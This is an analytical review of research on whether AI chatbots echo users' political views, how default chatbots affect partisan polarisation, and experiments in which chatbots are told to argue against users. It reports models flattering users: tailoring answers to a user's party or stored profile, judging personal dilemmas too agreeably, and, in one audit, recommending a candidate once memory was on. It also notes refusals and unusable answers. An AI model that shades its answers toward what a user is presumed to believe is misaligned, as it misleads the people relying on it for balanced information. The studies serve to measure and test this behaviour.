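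For every model, the party and opinion cues together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects. The average shift, ignoring direction, was 3.8 to 7.1 points with both cues, while the separate shifts added up to between 6.6 and 10.5 points.

Echoing based on the user's identity is also harder to notice. When the model was given only the event, the judges flagged 18% of responses for treating one position as the only defensible one. This rose to 38% when the user stated an opinion, but only to 30% when the model was given the user's type and no opinion. Answers can lean towards the user's group while appearing to weigh both sides, and a researcher who checks transcripts for obvious flattery would miss many of them.

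These numbers probably overstate the effect of a passing mention of a party. The identity prompt described the group and told the model it was writing an analysis for a user with that background, which comes close to asking it to tailor the answer. The scores are also rough, since the correlation between the model judges' ratings and human ratings was 0.63 in a check of 100 responses to users with both cues. On the other hand, each test was a single exchange, and Fu and colleagues expect echoing to grow over a longer conversation.

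*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, using questions from national election surveys in the United States, Britain and Australia. It described users by ideology, race, gender, age and education in 2,700 combinations. Only ideology had a large effect on the answers. The two commercial models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, echoed users least, but their answers to liberal and conservative users still differed by 0.61 and 0.68 points on a five-point scale. Qwen 3.6 27B had the largest gap, at 1.48 points.

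The same researchers also tested the wording of questions without describing the user. They replaced terms that one side of a debate prefers with terms that the other side prefers, while keeping the question the same. This alone reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of question pairs for seven models that anyone can download, and in 4.2% for three commercial models. The effect was especially large for gun control, where answers to the two wordings differed by about a point. Changing a user's stated party is therefore not enough to test a gun-law chatbot, because real supporters and opponents of gun laws would also phrase their messages differently.

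### Long conversations and stored profiles

A description in a prompt is a crude substitute for weeks of conversation. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks, asking whatever they normally would. They averaged 90 queries each. The researchers then gave these conversations to several models as background and compared the models' answers with those given without it.

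The researchers measured general agreeableness with ten personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum. In each case, the forum's users had decided that the person asking was in the wrong, and an answer counted as too agreeable if it did not hint at this. For three of the five models, the largest increases came from a stored profile, a summary of the student that the researchers had extracted from the conversations. With the profile, the share of too-agreeable answers rose by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. With the full conversations, it rose by only 12, 2 and 4 points, respectively. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either.

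The prompt that supplied the profile also told the model to personalise its answer, so the instruction may have mattered more than the information. For Llama 4 Scout, unrelated conversations with nothing about the student raised the share by 15 points. Evidently, a long prompt alone causes some of what looks like accommodation to a user, and a placebo would reveal this effect.

The political part of the study produced much weaker effects. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained a possible government policy on topics such as immigration, abortion and taxes, with and without access to the student's conversations. The students rated how closely each explanation matched their own politics, from 1 to 4. Access to the conversations made no significant difference on average, but it did when the model could work out the student's views. Explanations matched the student's politics a quarter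 to half a point more closely when the student judged the model's guess about those views very accurate than when the model had made no guess. GPT 4.1 Mini guessed at least somewhat accurately for 71% of students and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%, even though few of the conversations were about politics.

General agreeableness and political echoing therefore need separate tests. The researchers did not give GPT 5.1 the political task, so its steady performance on personal dilemmas does not show that it would hold a political position.

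### The Princeton audit of ChatGPT

Most audits send questions to a model through a programming interface, which leaves out the memory and hidden instructions of the product people use. The Algorithms+Elections Project, based at Princeton University, audited ChatGPT through users' own accounts. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, just before the midterm elections, it recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. Participants told the researchers their politics, but the researchers did not pass this on to ChatGPT.

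A browser extension then sent each question through the participant's account twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered the Senate candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and voting advice. One was whom to vote for in Texas if the cost of living matters most. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), with no indication of which answers had used memory.

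Asking twice in each setting let the researchers separate the effect of memory from chance. For example, if two answers in the same setting differed by 0.5 points on average, and an answer with memory differed from one without it by 0.6, memory would account for the extra 0.1. The actual extra difference was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale.

That figure includes changes in either direction. Movement towards the participant's own party averaged 0.10 standard deviations, or a little under 0.1 points. If the effect was equally large in both parties, memory moved Democrats' and Republicans' answers apart by less than 0.2 points, about 3% of the scale's range. The 0.61-point gap that Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found for Claude Haiku 5.5 is about 15% of the range of their scale. The questions and models differ, so the comparison is loose, but ChatGPT's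 memory clearly had a much weaker effect than an explicit label has in the laboratory.

ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only two of its 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. The slant came mainly from what the answers emphasised, and the researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026) quotes the project as finding smaller differences, including slightly fewer citations of government websites and answers that were 3% shorter.

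Individual answers sometimes changed far more than the average. One Michigan Democrat's main concern was protecting democracy. Without memory, ChatGPT's answer scored a neutral 0, but with memory it scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. For a Republican in Ohio who cared most about prescription drug costs, turning memory on moved the rating from −1.5 to 0. The researchers chose these two cases as illustrations, so they are weak evidence of how common such changes are. But Jain and colleagues found political echoing only where a model could infer the user's views, and many people's ChatGPT histories probably contain nothing about politics. So a small average change could mean no change for most users and a noticeable one for a few.

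The researchers describe the analysis as preliminary and warn that the numbers may change. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), which Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) posted nine days after the original, repeats the figures and the warning. The evidence that memory changes the slant of answers is also statistically stronger than the evidence that it moves them towards the user's party (p < 0.001 against p < 0.05). The audit measures only what memory adds. Participants did not argue with ChatGPT or tell it their opinions on the issues, whereas someone using a counterarguing chatbot would.

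### What to check before an experiment

These audits measured how much models side with the user when they haven't been instructed to disagree. An instruction to disagree has to overcome this tendency, which varies so much between models that a result for one is a poor guide to another. A tester should therefore use the same model, system prompt and memory settings that participants will have.

The test users should include people whose opinions don't fit their party, such as a Republican who wants stricter gun laws. A chatbot meant to argue against her views should make the case against stricter laws. But if the model relies on her party, as Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B did with the left-leaning conservative, it may assume that she opposes stricter laws and argue for them, which would mean agreeing with her.

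The chatbot also has to keep disagreeing after the user replies. Kaur (2025), in *Echoes of Agreement*, asked four models (DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.2, Command R and Mistral) to judge 62 political propositions on a scale from −2 to 2, then showed them an argument against each proposition. Their average answers moved 0.2 to 0.9 points towards the argument. DeepSeek-R1 went from mild agreement (0.39) to mild disagreement (−0.53). A chatbot that changes position after a good argument isn't necessarily flattering the user, but it does stop giving the counterargument that the experiment needs. These are older models and Kaur tested only one reply, so a tester should score every message of a full-length conversation. To avoid the expense of real participants, another language model can play the user, as in *AI Pandering* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT and Grok.

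Tests should also count refusals and unusable answers, because discarding them can make a chatbot appear to challenge both parties equally when it often gives conservatives no argument. In Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' study, Claude Haiku 5.5 at first refused 17.9% of the questions that came with a description of the user. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable answers to only 59%, even after repeated attempts, and failed more often when the user was conservative.

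Raters who don't know the user's party should score how strongly each message opposes the user's stated position. Researchers can then compare the scores for Democrats and Republicans before the experiment begins. If the chatbot argues forcefully with one party's supporters and hedges with the other's, the first group may change its opinions more, and researchers could wrongly attribute this to open-mindedness rather than to the chatbot's arguments.

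## Finding what a chatbot does to opinions when it is not told to disagree

Most people who discuss politics with a chatbot use a default one, which has not been told to disagree with them. If default chatbots already bring the parties' supporters closer together, a counterarguing chatbot is worth building only if it brings them closer still. If default chatbots push supporters apart, even a chatbot that left opinions unchanged would be an improvement.

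In a Swedish Internet Foundation survey covered in The Local's *Nine in ten Swedes believe AI generated fake images will influence election* (2026), more than four in ten Swedes expected AI to reduce people's understanding of political opponents by confirming existing opinions. Only 7% expected it to increase that understanding. Some commentators instead think chatbots will draw everyone towards the centre.

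### Deliberative polls as a standard

Hewitt and colleagues judged default chatbots against deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. A deliberative poll is meant to show what the public would think about an issue if it had the time and resources to study it. The organisers survey participants before and after they read briefing materials, discuss the issue in small groups and question opposing experts.

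The researchers chose this standard because it doesn't require anyone to decide which way opinions should move. A supporter and an opponent of a wealth tax can both accept hearing the other side and questioning experts as a fair way to change someone's mind. Participants also learn about the issue, and any who change their views do so mainly for reasons they endorse.

The researchers acknowledge that the standard has weaknesses. Somebody has to choose the briefing materials, and no choice is completely neutral. A chatbot could also move people in the opposite direction from the poll by supplying a fact that its participants never heard, and the standard would then count an improvement as a failure. The researchers therefore advise against training models to match the polls. For the question of polarisation, the polls are still useful as an example of political discussion after which the partisan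 gap shrank.

### What six default chatbots did

The experiment involved 4,088 Americans and 65 policy proposals from four polls held between 2019 and 2023. Each participant used a 0-to-10 scale to rate the proposals on one of 12 topics, then talked to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters discussed their topic and the rest discussed travel. In the political conversations, the system prompt contained only an instruction to keep the model's name and maker secret. Participants sent 6.6 messages on average, over about ten minutes.

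Afterwards, 44% of those who had discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. On the proposals about American politics, their answers moved by an average of 0.94 points in one direction or the other, though some of that is the random variation found between any two surveys. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the chatbot conversations, a statistically significant relationship. It did not appear in the travel group, so it came from discussing the topic.

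The chatbot conversations did not measurably reduce polarisation, as the polls had. The partisan gap shrank by 0.31 points on average in the polls but was 0.03 points wider after the conversations, which is not a significant change (p = 0.71). That p-value implies a standard error of roughly 0.08 points, so the experiment would very probably have detected a reduction as large as the polls'. The standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13 in the polls. After the conversations it rose by 0.11 for American politics and 0.10 for rules about chatbots, but the difference from the travel group was not significant (p = 0.07).

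A chatbot can shift opinions in the same direction as a poll without bringing the parties closer. Suppose Democrats average 8 and Republicans 4 on a proposal to end emissions from coal. If a poll moves them to 8.1 and 4.5, average support rises by 0.3 points and the gap falls from 4 to 3.6. If a chatbot moves them to 8.3 and 4.3, average support rises by the same amount but the gap is still 4. This second pattern, called parallel persuasion, fits the results because the chatbots' effects resembled the polls' both overall and among supporters of each party.

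Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the chatbots may have failed to reduce polarisation because they echoed users' views, but they did not test this. If the echoing had been strong, each camp would have heard its own arguments and the gap should have grown. The chatbots may instead have given everyone much the same information, whereas participants in the polls had to talk to people who disagreed with them. Scoring the transcripts for agreement with each user would help to separate these explanations.

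The six models had similar effects, so the result probably doesn't depend on one company's product. But the result may not apply to the most heated issues. Of the 65 proposals, 36 were about chatbots themselves, such as whether a chatbot designed to tell jokes should be allowed to cause offence. The other 29 covered taxes, benefits, voting and energy, and none concerned guns. Participants began with a message, which they could edit, asking the chatbot to be a discussion partner while they explored their own views. Someone who asks ChatGPT for help with an angry post would have a different kind of conversation.

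### Reddit before and after ChatGPT

People also use chatbots to write political comments online. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, looked for the effects of this on r/politics, the largest political forum on Reddit. They concluded that ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 made the forum more divided but more civil.

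The researchers scored almost 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 authors from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative). The score depends on which party's members of Congress used the phrases in a post or comment more often in 2021. For example, "gun violence" is a Democratic phrase and "voter ID laws" is a Republican one. They then classed authors as liberal-leaning, neutral or conservative-leaning by their average score between June and the start of December 2021.

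To allow for seasonal changes, they used a difference-in-differences design. They took the change in scores from autumn to winter in the year of ChatGPT's release and subtracted the change over the same months a year earlier:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{winter} - \text{autumn})_{2022/23} - (\text{winter} - \text{autumn})_{2021/22}$$

By this calculation, liberal-leaning authors' comments became 0.0030 points more liberal and conservative-leaning authors' comments 0.0026 points more conservative. The shift is less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The researchers call it substantial because it would move a typical comment into the most extreme 30% on its side, but more than half of all comments scored exactly zero, so even a tiny change moves a comment past many others.

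The table shows the change in each winter separately, calculated from the published coefficients. It covers all authors and the less active 90%, whom the researchers consider most likely to have used ChatGPT.

| Authors | Change in 2021/22, before ChatGPT | Change in 2022/23, with ChatGPT | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All liberal-leaning | +0.0029 | −0.0001 | −0.0030 |
| All conservative-leaning | −0.0029 | −0.0003 | +0.0026 |
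| Less active liberal-leaning | +0.0084 | +0.0002 | −0.0082 |
| Less active conservative-leaning | −0.0073 | −0.0001 | +0.0072 |

The two sides did not move apart in the winter after ChatGPT's release. Nearly all of the estimated effect comes from the previous winter, when they moved closer together. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured a departure from the earlier seasonal pattern, not a widening gap, but still attribute the departure to ChatGPT.

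Regression to the mean could explain it instead. The comments from autumn 2021 helped determine who counted as liberal or conservative. Someone who happened to write about gun violence that autumn might be classed as liberal, then return to their usual vocabulary in winter and appear to have moved right. This would not happen a year later, because neither that autumn's comments nor that winter's were used to classify anyone. Subtracting the first winter's drift from the second winter's stability would then give a result that looks like polarisation, even if ChatGPT had no effect.

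Several other results fit this explanation. The estimated effect is largest for authors with extreme scores and for those who commented least, whose averages are the least reliable. Its abrupt appearance at ChatGPT's release could reflect ChatGPT's influence, but it also fits regression to the mean, because the sorting period ended at almost the same date in the comparison year. When the researchers moved the assumed release date six months earlier, the effect reversed, which they took as evidence against an existing trend towards polarisation. Regression to the mean would also produce a reversal, because in that test the comparison year's "after" period began just as the sorting period did. Classifying authors by comments from before both comparison periods would show whether regression to the mean explains the effect.

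Wang and colleagues attribute the division to AI-assisted comments echoing what they answer. They classed the 30% of comments that an AI detector rated least human as AI-assisted, and found that these shifted further towards the slant of what they were answering. But the detector gave the median comment only a 0.165 probability of being human, even though most of the sample predates ChatGPT. The comments classed as AI-assisted were also longer, so they had more room to repeat phrases from the original post. The slant score counts phrases, not opinions, so an attack on "voter ID laws" registers as conservative. Its highest correlation with the scores of seven other classifiers is about 0.03.

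The finding on civility is stronger, because commenters were not sorted by hostility and the drop came in the winter after ChatGPT's release. But the drop was small, about 0.004 points on a measure with a standard deviation of 0.121. Comments classed as human became less hostile too. Wang and colleagues think people may have adapted to politer surroundings, but a calmer mood after the November 2022 midterm elections would have had the same effect, and their reported placebo tests cover only political slant. The measure also captures general hostility, which is different from coldness towards the other party.

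The study therefore gives little support to the claim that ChatGPT polarised the forum. The researchers stress that it also can't show whether anyone's beliefs changed, only what people posted.

### The case for a common centre

The *Financial Times* journalist John Burn-Murdoch argued in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (March 2026) that chatbots moderate opinion without being told to. He tested several chatbots using tens of thousands of survey responses. The responses came from the Cooperative Election Study, according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026). Grok guided conversations towards the centre-right, and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek towards the centre-left. On average, all of them drew hardliners on both sides away from extreme positions, even when they had information about the user's politics.

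The users were simulated, however. James Rosen-Birch explains in UnHerd (2026) that language models played them, and that Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's final opinion as a weighted average, with 80% for the user's starting position and 20% for the chatbot's response. In symbols, where $x_i$ is the user's opinion and $c_i$ is the chatbot's position:

$$x_i' = 0.8\,x_i + 0.2\,c_i$$

The formula gives the chatbot's position a 20% weight, so a user at 10 who talks to a chatbot at 6 always ends up at 9.2. Rosen-Birch objects that this weight comes from research on chatbots instructed to persuade, and that the research doesn't support applying it to everyone. The test provides evidence that chatbots' answers are less extreme than hardliners' opinions, but it can't show that people move towards those answers, because the formula assumes they do.

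In *AI may reverse political polarization. Don't get excited yet*, the historian Stephen Mihm (2026) compares chatbots to the few television networks that once gave most Americans the same news. He argues that models tend towards the middle because they produce the most likely answer. But the most likely answer depends on what the user has written, so models can echo people with opposite views. Mihm also cites a study in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication* in which people who discussed politics with chatbots moderated their views. This is almost certainly the study by Hruschka and Appel, who instructed their chatbots to oppose the participants, so it is not evidence about chatbots that are not told to disagree.

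### How centrist the answers are

The most detailed evidence about chatbots' positions comes from Sweden. For *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) gave six models 77 writing tasks, such as speeches and opinion pieces, on each of 107 policy proposals before the September 2026 election. Each task had three versions: one neutral, one in favour of the proposal and one against it. The models produced 148,302 texts, and another model rated each from −2 (entirely against the proposal) to +2 (entirely in favour).

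Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) summarises the result in its title. All six models were numerically closest to the Social Democrats, Sweden's largest party, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant. Closeness to any party is also hard to interpret because the researchers coded every party's position as −2, −1, 1 or 2. A model that wrote perfectly balanced texts would therefore be between 1 and 2 points from every party, and the actual distances, from 1.45 to 1.92 points, all fall within that range.

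An average near the middle can also come from one-sided texts. Grok's average score of −0.46 on whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender looks like mild opposition, but of its 74 usable texts, 11 were entirely in favour, 20 were entirely against and only 25 were balanced. A user who asks for one essay may therefore get a one-sided one. GPT was more consistently neutral, with mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 proposals.

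This neutrality largely disappears when the user takes a side. The models argued for a proposal in 83 to 93% of texts when asked to support it, and against it in 97 to 99% when asked to oppose it. Bruinsma and colleagues did not include earlier conversations with the user or measure effects on voters, and Bruinsma names both as next steps.

The centre also differs between countries. The Swedish researchers adapted their method from *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2026) and report that all the models in that American study leaned towards the Democrats. If a chatbot drew Americans towards such a position, Republicans would have to move further than Democrats.

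### Whether centrist answers bring users together

Burn-Murdoch's formula predicts that almost any default chatbot will reduce polarisation. If $G$ is the partisan gap and $c_D$ and $c_R$ are the chatbot's average positions when it talks to Democrats and Republicans, the new gap is

$$G' = 0.8\,G + 0.2\,(c_D - c_R)$$

On the gun-law scale, Democrats start at 8 and Republicans at 3, a gap of 5. A chatbot that takes position 5 with everyone shrinks the gap to 4. One that moderately echoes each side, answering Democrats at 7 and Republicans at 4, shrinks it to 4.6. The gap grows only if the chatbot's answers to the two groups are further apart than the users' own opinions.

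Hewitt and colleagues found no such reduction in real people. One possible reason is parallel persuasion, in which people move in the direction of the arguments they hear, not towards the position of whoever makes them. Suppose a chatbot at 6 mostly gives reasons for stricter gun laws. The formula moves a Democrat at 8 down to 7.6, but parallel persuasion moves both her and the Republican at 3 up. If the chatbot gives equally strong reasons for both sides, their effects may cancel out and leave both people where they started. So a chatbot can give centrist answers without bringing its users closer together.

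Mihm worries that chatbots will create a new groupthink, because models favour conventional wisdom over minority views. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes an experiment, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, in which participants wrote with an AI assistant that made biased suggestions, and their attitudes moved towards its position. Most did not notice the bias, and warning them about it did not prevent the shift, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues*. But an average shift towards the assistant's position doesn't show that participants moved closer to each other.

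In two experiments reported in *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*, seeing an AI summary of an online discussion made people's own comments more similar to the summary in meaning. They may have borrowed its framing without changing their opinions. Opinions did not converge in Hewitt and colleagues' experiment, although a ten-minute conversation can't show the effect of relying on the same few models for years.

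## Instructing a chatbot to argue against the user's position

Default chatbots left the partisan gap roughly unchanged, so researchers who want a chatbot to narrow it use the system prompt to instruct it to disagree with the user. Their method comes from research on conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts to correct such beliefs had failed because the evidence was not compelling enough or not tailored to the believer. They had GPT-4 Turbo argue with each believer using evidence that addressed that person's belief. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still present two months later.

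Those are the original figures. In September 2026 the researchers added correction data to the study's data archive. In the abstract there, the number of believers in the main analyses is now 2,044, down from 2,190 in the original abstract.

### The procedure

Political experiments of this kind start by asking for the user's position, usually on a numbered scale. In an experiment on American support for Ukraine, Walter offered seven answers, from stopping all support (1) to doing whatever it takes to help Ukraine win (7). Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, averaged the answers to three questions so that one careless answer would matter less. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, also asked people to explain their opinion in their own words.

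The software then passes the user's position to the model. Walter's model received no other information about the user, so it had no party label to repeat. Withholding the user's background makes the arguments only slightly less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues tried several ways of personalising arguments, some using party affiliation, and these increased persuasion by an average of only 0.43 points on a 100-point scale.

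Next, the system prompt sets a target. Walter chose the midpoint, but if people would not go that far, the model should try to move someone at 7 at least to 6, and someone at 1 at least to 2. Argyle and colleagues had their model argue for the opposite side. The gun-law scale runs from 0 to 10, so a chatbot following Walter's rule would try to move a user at 6 to the midpoint of 5. A chatbot told to argue for the opposite side would give her the case against stricter laws and, if it were very persuasive, could move her past the midpoint and make her an opponent.

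Expert consensus is a third possible target. It suits conspiracy theories because, as Walter points out, science overwhelmingly supports one position on vaccines or the Moon landing. Opinions about Ukraine depend partly on values, so evidence alone can't settle them. On a partisan issue, a chatbot that defends the consensus could also end up arguing mostly with one party's supporters.

The model also needs arguments, and Walter supplied two fact-checked lists, one for people who wanted less support for Ukraine and one for people who wanted more. The first describes American aid as 0.35% of a year's national income, under the heading "We don't pay all that much". The second begins "We pay a lot" and puts total support at about $175 billion. Both figures may be accurate, but the two users would come away with opposite impressions of the same spending, so checking each fact does not make the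 conversation balanced.

Walter's model had to acknowledge the participant's view, ask for reasons, and offer two arguments straight away. Walter called the model a "neutral persuader" in the prompt but instructed it to make clear that it considered the moderate position best. Participants had six minutes for the conversation. Argyle and colleagues required exactly six turns, while Hackenburg and colleagues allowed between two and ten. After the conversation, the survey repeated the original question.

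Hackenburg and colleagues used a similar procedure, but their models argued for a stance that the researchers had fixed in advance, whatever the user thought. Only users who disagreed with that stance therefore heard a counterargument. Their experiments measure persuasion and do not directly test whether a chatbot reduces polarisation.

### Walter's experiment on Ukraine

In December 2024, Walter assigned 811 Americans to either a chatbot that argued for the midpoint or a control chatbot, both running on GPT-4o. The table shows how participants' distance from the midpoint changed.

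| | Control chatbot | Counterarguing chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Moved closer to the midpoint | 9.1% | 32.8% |
| Kept the same answer | 83.7% | 62.1% |
| Moved further from the midpoint | 6.7% | 4.6% |
| Switched sides at the same distance | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The paper's headline result is that the chatbot reduced polarisation by about 20 percentage points, but Walter never defines that figure. It is not the difference in how many people moved closer to the midpoint, which was 23.7 percentage points. It is probably a percentage of the distance at which people started. Compared with the control chatbot, the counterarguing chatbot brought people 0.39 scale points closer to the midpoint. Because Walter had excluded people who chose the midpoint, everyone started 1, 2 or 3 points away. If the average starting distance was just under 2 points, then

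$$\frac{0.39}{1.95} = 0.20$$

On this reading, polarisation fell by 20 per cent, not 20 percentage points, so the average participant ended up about a fifth closer to the middle than they would have after talking to the control chatbot. This does not mean a fifth of participants became moderates. Most people gave the same answer as before, and those who moved towards the midpoint most often moved by one step.

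The difference between liberals' and conservatives' average positions also shrank, from 1.86 to 1.58 points, or 15%. In the control group it grew from 1.80 to 1.84, so the relative narrowing was 0.32 points. This is less than the change in distance from the midpoint might suggest, because opinion on Ukraine did not divide entirely along ideological lines. A conservative who moves from 6 to 4, for example, becomes more moderate but also pulls the conservative average further from the liberal one. If all liberals had started above the midpoint and all conservatives below it, and each side had moved 0.39 points inwards, the gap would have narrowed by 0.78.

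These results are harder to interpret because Walter compared a chatbot that argues back with a control chatbot designed to reinforce the user's views. Its instructions were to make participants "feel validated in their opinions", strengthen their confidence and avoid any question that might prompt doubt. The September 2025 version of the paper describes the control chatbot as one that confirms existing views, while the December version calls it neutral.

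The control chatbot does not seem to have made people much more extreme. Slightly more of its users moved towards the midpoint than away from it, so most of the 0.39-point difference must come from people who talked to the counterarguing chatbot. But a truly neutral discussion might have led some people to soften their views on their own, and the control chatbot may have prevented that, so the experiment could overstate the effect of the counterarguments.

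Participants may also have given the answer the chatbot had just recommended. It argued for one option on the scale, and afterwards 7.5 times as many people chose that option as in the control group. Walter replies that the effect was more than three times as large as the typical effect of participants guessing what researchers want. But that benchmark comes from economic experiments, where participants don't spend six minutes with a chatbot that tells them which answer is best.

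The follow-up survey is a stronger defence, because the difference between the groups was still statistically significant a month later, in what looked like an unrelated study. The immediate effect among the people who returned was nearly the same as in the full sample, so they had not been unusually easy to persuade.

Feelings changed less than opinions. The two groups did not differ in how warmly they felt towards people with a very different opinion on Ukraine, or in whether they thought such people shared their moral values. But those who talked to the counterarguing chatbot said they understood such people better, and they were slightly less certain of their own opinion. Too few people clicked through to a news article or a message to Congress for any effect on behaviour to be detectable.

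### A chatbot, human persuaders and a written text

In August 2025, Walter compared the chatbot with two other ways of changing people's minds about whether the United States should admit fewer immigrants each year. Of 838 participants, about a third talked to the chatbot, a third talked to another person, and a third read a text.

The human persuaders were ordinary participants from the other side of the issue. Each could earn a $1 bonus by changing their partner's opinion, and was told to move the partner towards the midpoint without revealing that goal. They could use a list of ten arguments, five for each side. The chatbot had the same list, and the third group only read it.

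| | Change in distance from the midpoint | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | −0.14 | 0.016 |
| Human persuader | −0.10 | 0.143 |
| Written text | −0.24 | < 0.001 |

Walter concludes that all three reduced polarisation by roughly 10 percentage points and that none clearly outperformed the others. But the change after talking to a human was not statistically significant, so the claim that all three worked is too strong.

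The lack of clear differences also doesn't show that the methods worked equally well. Based on the published standard errors, the text's advantage over the chatbot could plausibly be anywhere from −0.07 to 0.27 points. At the top of that range, the text would be nearly three times as effective as the chatbot. In an analysis that adjusted for participants' starting positions and backgrounds, the text did about 0.13 points better than either kind of conversation. Those differences were only just significant before any correction for multiple comparisons.

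The lack of an untreated group is a bigger problem, because Walter could not subtract the drift of answers towards the midpoint that would have happened anyway. The three methods may have been equally effective, or they may all have had little or no effect.

The persuaders' own answers moved 0.12 points towards the midpoint, slightly more than those of the people they were trying to persuade, who had been told only to have a civil discussion. Perhaps reading arguments for both sides, or talking to an opponent, was enough to moderate the persuaders. But if most of that 0.12 was ordinary drift in survey answers, the human persuaders had no effect and the chatbot almost none. The small changes in Walter's Ukraine control group suggest less drift than that, but those participants had just spent six minutes with a chatbot that encouraged them to keep their opinions.

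Even without subtracting any drift, the chatbot's effect on immigration was little more than a third of its effect on Ukraine, although the model and the kind of prompt were the same. Views on immigration may be harder to change because people have heard the arguments for years. The control conditions differed, however, so any direct comparison is rough.

The chatbot had one advantage over a human, in how people felt about their opponents. Participants agreed slightly more that people on the other side shared their moral values after talking to the chatbot (by 2.9 points out of 100), and 2.6 points less after talking to a human, though that fall was not significant by itself. Part of the contrast may come from what people expected. Those who knew they were about to meet another person rated their opponents at 57 out of 100 for warmth, compared with 48 in the other two groups, so a later fall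 might just be a return to their usual feelings.

Participants in all three groups also said afterwards that they understood the other side less well, although the change was not significant in the chatbot group. In the Ukraine experiment, users of the counterarguing chatbot had reported more understanding than the control group. This method therefore does not reliably increase understanding.

### Why the chatbot did no better than the text

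Walter looked for an explanation in the transcripts. The chatbot conversations contained a median of five arguments, compared with three in the human ones. Within the chatbot group, each additional argument was associated with 0.10 points less movement towards the midpoint. Walter suggests that the chatbot produced too many arguments that added little new information.

Causation could easily run the other way. In the Ukraine experiment, the chatbot had instructions to end the conversation only once the participant was convinced, and Walter reports that it worked the same way for immigration. Stubborn people would then hear more arguments because they took longer to convince. Randomly varying the number of arguments would distinguish between the two explanations.

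Walter also attributes the persuasion to learning, because people who said they had learned more moved further towards the midpoint. But one published regression links learning to greater moderation and another links it to greater extremity, with coefficients of the same size. Both adjust for people's starting positions, so they should agree. The survey asked people how much of the information they already knew, so one analysis may have reversed the scale by mistake. Until Walter resolves this, the experiment is poor evidence for or against an effect of learning.

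### Conversation against a single message

Argyle and colleagues designed their experiments to find out whether a conversation persuades people better than a single message does. In May 2024 they recruited 1,862 Americans for an experiment on immigration and 1,819 for one on how far teachers should bring social and political views into the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each participant's initial position in one of four ways:

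- a single message with the strongest general arguments
- a single message tailored to the participant's background and views
- a six-turn conversation in which the model argued directly
- a six-turn "motivational interview", a counselling technique in which the model asks questions so that people find their own reasons to change

The control groups read a message or had a conversation about board games. Unlike Walter's control chatbot, neither reinforced anyone's political opinions.

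Two theories of persuasion predicted that the more elaborate methods would work better. One holds that people respond to arguments that fit their own values and circumstances. The other, the Elaboration Likelihood Model, holds that attitudes change more, and for longer, when people think hard about an argument. Replying to a chatbot should make them think harder than reading does.

The results supported neither prediction. The methods generally moved people by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and neither tailoring nor conversation clearly improved on the general message. The motivational interview was often the weakest, and on immigration it had no significant effect. It was also the only method that instructed the model not to introduce new arguments.

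The experiments also measured whether people saw their opponents as reasonable and deserving of respect. Opinions on immigration became more moderate without any increase in respect for opponents. On education, both kinds of conversation increased respect, but one of the model's arguments on that issue was for tolerance of different views.

Hackenburg and colleagues, by contrast, found that talking to a model changed opinions more than reading a message it had written. Their three experiments involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues, far more than in any of the other studies discussed here. In two of the experiments, some participants read a 200-word persuasive message by a model instead of talking to it. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.9 percentage points (41%) further than its written message did. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.6 points (52%). These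 figures imply that the written messages moved people by about 7 points, roughly twice as much as anything Argyle and colleagues tried.

### What could reconcile the results

The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect a difference between methods only if it was larger than about 1.5 points. If a message moves people by 2.5 to 4 points and a conversation moves them 41% more, the conversation adds between 1.0 and 1.6 points. Their experiments could easily have missed an advantage of that size, but they make it unlikely that a conversation added as much as 3 points on those two American issues.

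The amount of information is another possible explanation. Argyle and colleagues wanted to isolate the effect of conversation, so they tried to keep the arguments the same across methods. When they had a model summarise the main argument in each text, the summaries largely overlapped across methods, so their conversations made much the same case as the other methods. In the British experiments, conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, which left room for many more facts than a 200-word message.

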